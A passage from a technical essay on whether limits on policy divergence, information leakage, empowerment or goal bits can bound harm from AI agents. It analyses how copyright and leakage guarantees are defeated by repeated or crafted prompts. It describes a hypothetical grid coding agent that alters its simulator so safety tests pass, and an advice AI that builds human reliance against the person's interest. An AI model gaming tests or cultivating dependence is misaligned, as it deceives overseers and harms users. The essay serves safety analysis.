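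A 60% failure rate is acceptable for simulated molecules, but limiting the risk of rare disasters takes far more data. If the largest weight is 10 and the average weight is about 1, the allowance for the unseen case is roughly 10/(n + 10) of the worst harm, where n is the number of records. To certify that the chance of disaster is no more than one in a million, the gatekeeper would need about 10 million records, even if none of them contained a disaster. Prinster and colleagues also note that the guarantee is an average over situations, so the AI could still be dangerous in one of them. They add that the guarantee depends on the mix of situations staying the same.

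### Copyright as a test case

Researchers have already tried to limit one particular harm by closeness to a safe reference. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. They compare a model with a safe model that never saw the work in question. A model is k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work and every prompt, its divergence from the corresponding safe model is at most k bits. With max-divergence, this gives

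chance of copying the work ≤ 2^k × chance that the safe model produces it by accident.

Suppose the safe model would produce a given page by accident with probability 10⁻³⁰. With k = 10, the chance that the real model copies it is at most about 10⁻²⁷. Vyas and colleagues prove a similar result for KL divergence, but only if the log-likelihood ratio is rarely far from its average.

They also show how to build such a model without adding noise. They split the data in two and train a model on each half. If each work appears only once in the data, then for any work, at least one of the models has never seen it. For each possible output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scale the results up so they add to 1. Suppose each model recites a different memorised work half the time, neither would recite the other's work, and the two behave identically otherwise. The combined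 model then never recites either work, and its divergence from each model is only one bit.

Aloni Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-freeness can still allow a user to copy the training data word for word. In one construction, the safe model answers every prompt with ten random bits, so its answers contain no information about any work. The real model answers prompt number 1 with the first ten bits of its training data, prompt number 2 with the next ten, and so on. The safe model gives any particular answer with probability 2⁻¹⁰, so the divergence is ten bits for every prompt. A user can recover a text of 1,000 bits with 100 prompts.

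A smaller k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the model can answer with a single bit that is right 53.6% of the time. If someone repeats the prompt about a thousand times and the answers are independent, the majority answer will be right 99% of the time.

Log-likelihood ratios still add correctly here. A hundred answers can differ from random bits by a total of 1,000 bits, which is exactly enough to turn a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ into certainty. The definition limits each answer but not the number of answers a user can get.

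Aloni Cohen's other construction needs only one prompt. Copyright protects the way an author expresses ideas, but not the ideas themselves, so a user may legitimately describe a book's ideas to the model. Suppose a training method stores each work under a description of its ideas and recites the work when it receives that description. Vyas and colleagues' method splits the data between two models, so only one has stored the book. Given the description, that model assigns the book a probability of 1 and everything else 0. The other model gives every text, including the book, a tiny probability. The method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each text, which is zero for everything except the book, and then scales up, so the book's probability becomes 1.

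The combined model therefore recites the book with probability 1. This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because k can vary with the prompt in their construction, and it is very large for this prompt. But knowing that k is usually small doesn't protect a user on prompts like this one.

Real models show some signs of the same weakness. Aloni Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image model built with a version of Vyas and colleagues' method. By querying the model repeatedly and keeping the closest match, they raised the chance of copying a target image from 0.40% to 13.64%. With prompts designed to elicit the image, the chance rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. The version they attacked differs from the original method, so the result is strong evidence but not a definitive test.

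A fixed k can also fail to protect when the prompt makes copying likely. If a user pastes in a whole poem and asks the model to repeat it, even the safe model will do so. Vyas and colleagues regard this as reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor for what people paste into it. For a gatekeeper, however, this could be dangerous, because an attacker's message might contain instructions that the trusted policy would also follow. Closeness to that policy would then give no protection.

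A limit on divergence generally protects against harm only if it covers the whole interaction and the reference policy is safe in the situations the interaction reaches. Aloni Cohen's clean-room protection compares everything a user might produce over any number of prompts with what the same user would have produced if the model had never seen a copyrighted work. Differentially private training can provide this protection because it uses the privacy budget once, to produce the model, and every later prompt counts as post-processing, which uses no more of the budget.

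If the training data give access to N copyrighted works, and a careful user in the clean-room setting would accidentally copy any of them with probability at most β, then the chance of copying with the real model is at most (e^ε × N + 1) × β when δ is zero. With ε = 1, N = 10,000 and β = one in a billion, the bound is about one in 37,000. The proof requires that at most one item in the data derives from any one copyrighted work. Aloni Cohen considers this feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for the data behind a large general-purpose model. Users also can't check their own β.

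### What the trusted policy must supply

The guarantee limits the AI's harm to a multiple of the trusted policy's harm, so somebody has to know that the trusted policy's harm is low over the same period of use. A clerk with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster each day has about a one-in-a-million chance over 1,000 days. If the guarantee's multiplier is also 1,000, it allows the AI about a one-in-1,000 chance over that period. If the clerk sends 50 emails a day and the AI sends 50,000, the firm would also need to know what would happen if somebody with the clerk's habits sent 50,000 a day, including whether suppliers could still check them all.

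Such a low risk would also be hard to measure. By the same arithmetic as for hazards, the firm would need about three billion independent runs without a disaster to show from records alone that the risk is below one in a billion per run. The firm might have good reasons to believe the risk is lower than it can prove from its records, such as the clerk having no access to anything dangerous. But the guarantee would then depend mostly on those reasons, which might not apply to an AI with wider access.

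The number of copies matters for the same reason. If any one of 1,000 copies could cause the disaster, and each has a chance of up to one in a million, the total can reach about one in 1,000. Separate budgets for each copy can be even less protective when the harm requires several copies to act together. Suppose a market runs out of a vital part if 20 purchasing agents all place a bulk order in the same hour. A clerk in the same role would place one in any given hour with probability one in 1,000. If clerks decide independently, the chance that 20 do so together is 10⁻⁶⁰. But if each agent has its own budget of ln 1000, all 20 can place the order with certainty. If all the agents share one budget of ln 1000, the chance is at most 10⁻⁵⁷.

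Real clerks don't decide independently, because they read the same news and worry about the same shortages. The chance that 20 clerks act together could therefore be far higher than 10⁻⁶⁰, and the shared budget multiplies the actual chance. To use this budget, the firm needs to estimate how much harm 20 clerks would do together, which it can't learn by studying one clerk at a time.

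## Can a limit on information stand in for a limit on harm?

A gatekeeper that can't estimate harm and has no trusted policy to compare with could still limit the information in an AI's outputs. It could cap the total number of bits the outputs carry, or only the bits they reveal about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon.

### Mutual information and capacity

Mutual information is how many bits one variable reveals about another on average. For an input X and an output Y, it is

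I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

The entropy of Y, written H(Y), measures how uncertain Y is. It is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the value Y takes. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X.

The drug use survey records the true answer with probability 3/4. Suppose 20% of people use drugs. Then 35% of the records are "yes", which gives each record an entropy of 0.934 bits. Someone who knew the true answer would still have 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the record because of the noise. The difference, 0.123 bits, is how much the record reveals about the person.

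A channel's capacity is the highest mutual information that any distribution of inputs can produce. The survey's mutual information is highest when half of the people use drugs, which gives it a capacity of 0.189 bits. A noiseless channel has a capacity of log₂ M bits, where M is the number of outputs that a receiver can tell apart. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) treats this capacity as the worst-case rate at which an AI agent could leak information through an interface.

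Post-processing can't increase mutual information, just as it can't increase privacy loss.

### When bit counts add

Mutual information also has a chain rule much like the identity for privacy loss. For a secret S and two outputs,

I(S; Y₁, Y₂) = I(S; Y₁) + I(S; Y₂ | Y₁).

The last term is what the second output reveals to someone who has already seen the first. It can be much larger than what the second output reveals alone. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) illustrates this with the XOR example, in which one output is a random bit and the other is the secret bit XORed with it. Each output alone reveals nothing about the secret, so a gatekeeper that adds up the separate counts gets zero, even though the two outputs together reveal one bit.

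Adding noise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Cross-Silo De-Anonymization Under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) repeats the example with fresh noise on both outputs. If the noise flips each output with probability 1/4, as in the survey, each output alone still reveals exactly zero bits, but the two together reveal 0.046 bits.

The gatekeeper can bound the total leak by adding up the capacity of each output, which is the most it can reveal on average whatever came before it, provided that each output depends only on the secret and on fresh noise. In the survey, a first "yes" raises the chance that the person uses drugs from 20% to 43%. The next record then reveals 0.185 bits on average, more than the 0.123 bits of the first. But each record has a capacity of 0.189 bits, so three records reveal at most 0.57 bits on average. As with privacy loss, the bound holds even if the analyst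 picks each question after reading the earlier answers, but not if the outputs share randomness, as they do in the XOR example.

### Information censorship

Glukhov and colleagues apply these ideas to dangerous knowledge. Their measure, impermissible information leakage, counts only how much more confident a user becomes in a dangerous answer. If the user's confidence in that answer goes from p to p′, the leakage is

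p′ × log₂(p′/p).

If the user's confidence in a dangerous answer rises from 10% to 90%, the score is 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but scores only 0.03 bits, because the user still doesn't believe the answer. To get the expected leakage, Glukhov and colleagues add up these scores over all the dangerous answers and average over the replies the model might give.

Mutual information would count harmless answers too. Suppose a user asks a model what is in a locked cabinet, and thinks there is a 10% chance it holds explosives, a 45% chance it holds paint and a 45% chance it holds glue. If the model correctly answers that it holds paint, the user has learned a lot, but nothing dangerous.

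A defence provides information censorship if the expected leakage stays below a chosen limit for every set of questions and every plausible set of prior beliefs. Checking all the combinations of k questions would be impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues look for a bound based on single replies. If each reply leaks at most ε bits (ε is now a number of bits, not a privacy loss), their theorem gives

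leakage from k replies ≤ kε + I(Y₂; Y₁ | S) + … + I(Yₖ; Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁ | S).

Each extra term measures how much a reply reveals about the earlier replies to someone who already knows the true answer S. In the XOR example, anyone who knows the secret can work out the first output from the second, so the extra term is one bit, which is the bit missing from the separate counts.

The extra terms are zero if the true answer determines the replies, or if the replies are independent once we know the true answer. This might be realistic for a model that consistently reports one correct fact. It is less realistic when the replies depend on the same random choice or the same mistaken source.

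However, the proof doesn't work for the measure in the theorem, because its last step sums over all answers, including innocent ones. The cabinet is a counterexample. Suppose the model will truthfully answer only "Is it paint?" and "Is it glue?". Each reply has an expected leakage of 0.086 bits, and the truth determines both replies, so the theorem's bound for the pair is 0.17 bits. But the pair's expected leakage is actually 0.33 bits, since two "no" replies together reveal that the cabinet holds explosives. The theorem does hold for ordinary mutual information, which is never less than the impermissible kind. A gatekeeper could cap that instead, but doing so would also restrict innocent knowledge.

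Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence based on randomised response. The model gives its real reply with probability t and otherwise an empty one, where t is ε, the leakage allowed per reply, divided by the most that any reply could leak. Suppose a reply could leak up to 2 bits and the developer wants 100 replies to leak at most 1 bit in total. Then ε is 0.01 bits and t is 0.5%, so users get an empty reply 199 times out of 200. The model's usefulness falls in the same proportion wherever the defence applies.

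They also derive a limit on how useful any defence of this kind can be. If what an honest user wants to know largely follows from the dangerous answer, the user can't learn much, except by becoming more confident in an innocent answer. Their attack with innocent-looking questions suggests the underlying problem is real.

### Leakage over many answers

Later experiments show that leakage can grow with the number of answers, but not always in proportion. In tests on seven models, *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that the number of questions an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the bits each answer leaks.

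*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) studies firms that disguise their prices and costs before sending them to a language model. Each of 60 test firms asked 16 questions about the same product. When a firm used a new random disguise each time, an observer could recover more of the true figures as the questions accumulated. When it reused one disguise, recovery stayed near the level for a single question. Shared randomness causes the leak in the XOR example, but here it limits the leak, because the observer learns little new from seeing the same disguise again. A gatekeeper therefore can't tell whether reusing randomness is safe without knowing how the outputs depend on it.

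Leaks may also come mostly at the start. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed conversations between agents for 20 turns. Its main set of 970 runs had 311 first-time disclosures, of which 188 came between the first and third turns and only 69 in the last ten. Across all the channels it examined, turns that asked an agent to confirm something led to disclosure 25.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. Counting the same number of bits for every turn would be too strict for most turns and too lenient for requests to confirm.

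Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study agents that work in a chain, each with its own secret. If each agent's output reveals at most ε bits about that agent's secret, then by their theorem the final output of N agents reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε bits about all the secrets, or 1,023ε for ten agents. The bound roughly doubles with each added agent, which they attribute to later agents reusing earlier outputs. They report a similar trend in their experiments.

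The theorem assumes that the secrets are independent, but it also needs the agents' other inputs to be independent. Suppose two agents receive the same random bit. The first passes on its secret XORed with that bit, and the second uses the bit to recover the first agent's secret and publishes it. Neither output reveals anything about its own agent's secret, so the theorem's limit is zero, yet the final output reveals one bit. The formula can therefore be wrong when agents share inputs, as they often will when working on the same request. If the other inputs are independent, the formula is too loose, because the chain rule gives a limit of only Nε, with no doubling.

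The bits are also hard to measure. Calculating mutual information exactly is impractical for language models, so Asif and Mohammadi Amiri train a neural network to estimate it. In principle, the estimate approaches the true value from below. Such an estimate is useful for reducing leakage during training, but a gatekeeper needs one that is never too low.

The gatekeeper must also know which accounts' answers to add together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers defences that track each user's past questions under a stable account, but notes that attackers may change accounts. Two people with separate accounts could also pool what they learn.

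### One bit or eight million

The number of bits an AI agent sends is a poor measure of harm that doesn't consist of somebody learning something. Suppose a finance director asks the office agent whether to release a £2 million payment, and the account belongs to a fraudster. The reply "yes" carries at most one bit, while a harmless one-megabyte report can carry up to eight million. Any cap that allows the report also allows the "yes", and only a cap of zero would block the "yes".

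A limit on information does limit harm that requires a long secret. Suppose a thief needs a random 40-bit password, and the AI's output can take at most 1,024 values, or ten bits. The thief has one best guess for each value, so the chance of guessing correctly is at most 1,024 divided by 2⁴⁰, or about one in a billion.

This works because the limit is on the number of possible outputs. A cap on mutual information gives much weaker protection. An output that reveals the whole password with probability 1/4, and otherwise nothing, also carries ten bits on average, but it lets the thief succeed at least a quarter of the time. Randomised response leaks in this way because it occasionally lets a complete reply through. Limits on KL divergence have the same weakness.

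### Messages from a fixed list

Limiting the number of possible messages can make an AI safe in another way. If the AI can only output one of N prepared messages, and the firm has checked them all and would accept any of them, the firm doesn't need to trust the AI's choice. The number of bits, log₂ N, then determines how much checking is needed. A person could read the 1,024 messages that ten bits allow, but not the roughly one billion that thirty bits allow.

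Metere's typed dispatch has this form. A program between the language model and its tools has a list D of capabilities that the agent may use, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. Requests for capabilities on the list go through, and all others get the same refusal. There are therefore |D| + 1 possible results, so each request carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits, or 3.46 bits for ten capabilities.

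This counts only the name of the capability, not the details of the request. If the office agent can read files, send emails and place orders, the cap is log₂ 4, or two bits, but a single email could contain the entire payroll file. Metere also acknowledges that the agent can reveal sensitive information in ordinary messages to the user, which don't go through the dispatch. The design controls which kinds of action the agent can take, but the two-bit cap doesn't limit what it can communicate.

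The firm could also limit the details by replacing free text with a form. If the agent can order one to ten boxes of paper from one of four suppliers, there are 40 possible orders, plus the option of not ordering. That makes 41 messages, or 5.4 bits, and the firm could check every one.

The firm would still have to consider sequences, since ten orders, each acceptable on its own, can together block the fire exit. If each request has 11 possible results, eight requests can produce about 214 million sequences. Metere proposes that a computer check every sequence of this length. But 100 requests can produce about 10¹⁰⁴ sequences, too many to check one by one. Metere's check also tests only for changes to the outside world that don't match the log of approved actions, which is a narrower category than harm.

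A short list of possible outputs can prevent accidental leaks too. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave language models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked them to write a story. A second model could often match the word to the right story. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models tended to tell one of a few stock jokes whatever the secret was. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that harmless outputs carry information about a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. It suggests that developers may need information-theoretic guarantees on how models generate text, as well as training and filters.

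### Advice that changes its reader

Whether a message is acceptable can also change as the AI is used. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. In each round, the person follows the advice with some probability, called reliance, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Some messages increase reliance. If a message closes a share η of the gap between current reliance and 1, and a share δ of reliance fades each round, then

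next reliance = (1 − δ) × reliance + η × (1 − reliance).

In Oberman's smallest example, the AI can send only three messages, so each carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The person would always choose a hard but valuable task over an easy one if left alone. Two of the messages steer the person towards the easy task. One of these gives the most helpful answer, and the other is slightly less helpful but increases reliance. The third message tells the person to carry on with the hard task. The AI receives approval from the person, and this approval rises with reliance.

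Suppose the reliance-building message has η = 0.01 and loses the AI 0.1 units of approval, reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. Under Oberman's formula, the AI's best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds. By then the person follows the advice about 47% of the time, which leaves them doing the valuable task only about 53% of the time. A cap on the bits in each message would not prevent this. Nor would a check that each message moves the person's behaviour by no more than their current reliance allows, because every possible message passes that check.

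Oberman finds that limits from outside the conversation work better. If the firm wipes the AI's influence every 15 rounds, building reliance is never worthwhile in this example, but it becomes worthwhile if the wipe comes every 16 rounds. A fixed cap on reliance also helps. With the same 5% discount, a 1% cap ensures that a person who sticks to their own best plan loses at most 4 of the 20 units of value they could have had alone. Neither measure reverses damage from earlier advice. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, and it doesn't measure how quickly real users become reliant.

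### Empowerment as a measure of influence

Researchers already measure influence in bits. One such measure is empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later detect. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it as a measure of how well prepared an agent is, whatever its goal. For example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. An agent with zero empowerment can't change anything it can perceive.

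Empowerment measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses that influence. A cap on empowerment would restrict the agent's options in advance, which may be sensible when nobody knows what it will do. But the measure excludes effects the agent can't detect. If the office agent emails the payroll file to a competitor and never sees the consequences, those consequences add nothing to its empowerment.

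In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) avoid this problem by measuring influence on everything that happens, not just on what the agent detects. They compare empowerment with a measure of human power that Heitzig had proposed with Potham. That measure is based on how likely a person would be to achieve each goal they might have, if they tried. With the simplest settings, it is the logarithm of the sum of those probabilities.

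In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can offer the person seven switches unrelated to the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8³, or 512, possible histories and nine bits of empowerment. If the robot instead lets the person pursue the goals, the person can reach any one of the four at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories and 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would offer the switches, and the person would have no chance of achieving any goal.

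A gatekeeper that capped an AI's own empowerment could make the opposite mistake. Over the same three steps, seven light switches would give the AI nine bits. A single button that empties the firm's bank account would give it only two, since the AI can press it at any of the three steps or not at all.

Anyone who can reliably achieve any of N mutually exclusive goals must have at least log₂ N bits of empowerment, so a low cap on empowerment would limit how many different outcomes an AI could reliably choose between, but not how bad those outcomes could be. In simulations of 1,000 random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.58 between empowerment and a quantity that rises with human power. These environments had no irrelevant switches, so the correlation could be much lower where an agent has many options that don't matter.

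### How many bits a safe goal needs

People who want to avoid harm must also give an AI information about what they want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about the designers' true goal a proxy goal must carry before a very capable AI can safely pursue it. In their example, a coding agent for an electricity grid has a proxy goal of reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so the tests still pass.

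They define a catastrophe by comparison with two AIs that don't know the true goal. The first also knows nothing about its environment, so it will probably be useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second knows its environment well and pursues an arbitrary goal, so it could do enormous damage. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the levels these two AIs would reach.

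If the AI is to stay above the threshold, their main theorem requires the proxy to carry at least

(1/p) × KL(V ‖ b) bits about the true goal.

The KL term is the divergence between two yes-or-no variables whose probabilities of "yes" are V and b. Here b is the average true value of pursuing the best arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. The number p is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is one in a million, the designers can't tell which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify safe outcomes for roughly a million situations.

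Suppose V is 0.5, and both b and p are one in a million. The KL term is then about 9 bits, and the proxy needs at least 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte, which is small enough to be practical. Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and the proxy might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But a proxy needs only enough bits to pick out some safe outcome, which takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. They might be, if safety depends on getting trillions of separate details right, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

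The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. People's preferences don't fit this assumption, since "don't cause a blackout" rules out a vast number of outcomes at once. A second theorem allows for clusters of outcomes with the same value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the required number of bits could still be huge. They argue this for a special case in which the outcomes in a cluster are either all possible or all impossible. If instead each of a million outcomes in a cluster had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, at least one would be possible 63% of the time, and the factor of a million in the formula would shrink to about 1.6.

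The designers must also set the goal before the AI learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing this requirement by letting the AI ask questions and by correcting the goal as problems appear. A gatekeeper that refers doubtful actions to a person would provide some of that feedback, though it might come too late to prevent a disaster that happens only once.

Limiting the AI's capability changes the answer. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a tiny amount of information about the true goal can be enough for an AI to do better than it could with none, if a KL penalty like the one in RLHF keeps it close enough to an uninformed policy. The only other condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, so that choosing between them can help.

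The proof shows that a suitable proxy and strength of penalty exist, but not how to find them or how large the improvement would be. It also assumes that the starting policy contains too little information about the world to do much damage, whereas a language model already contains a great deal when developers apply the penalty to it.
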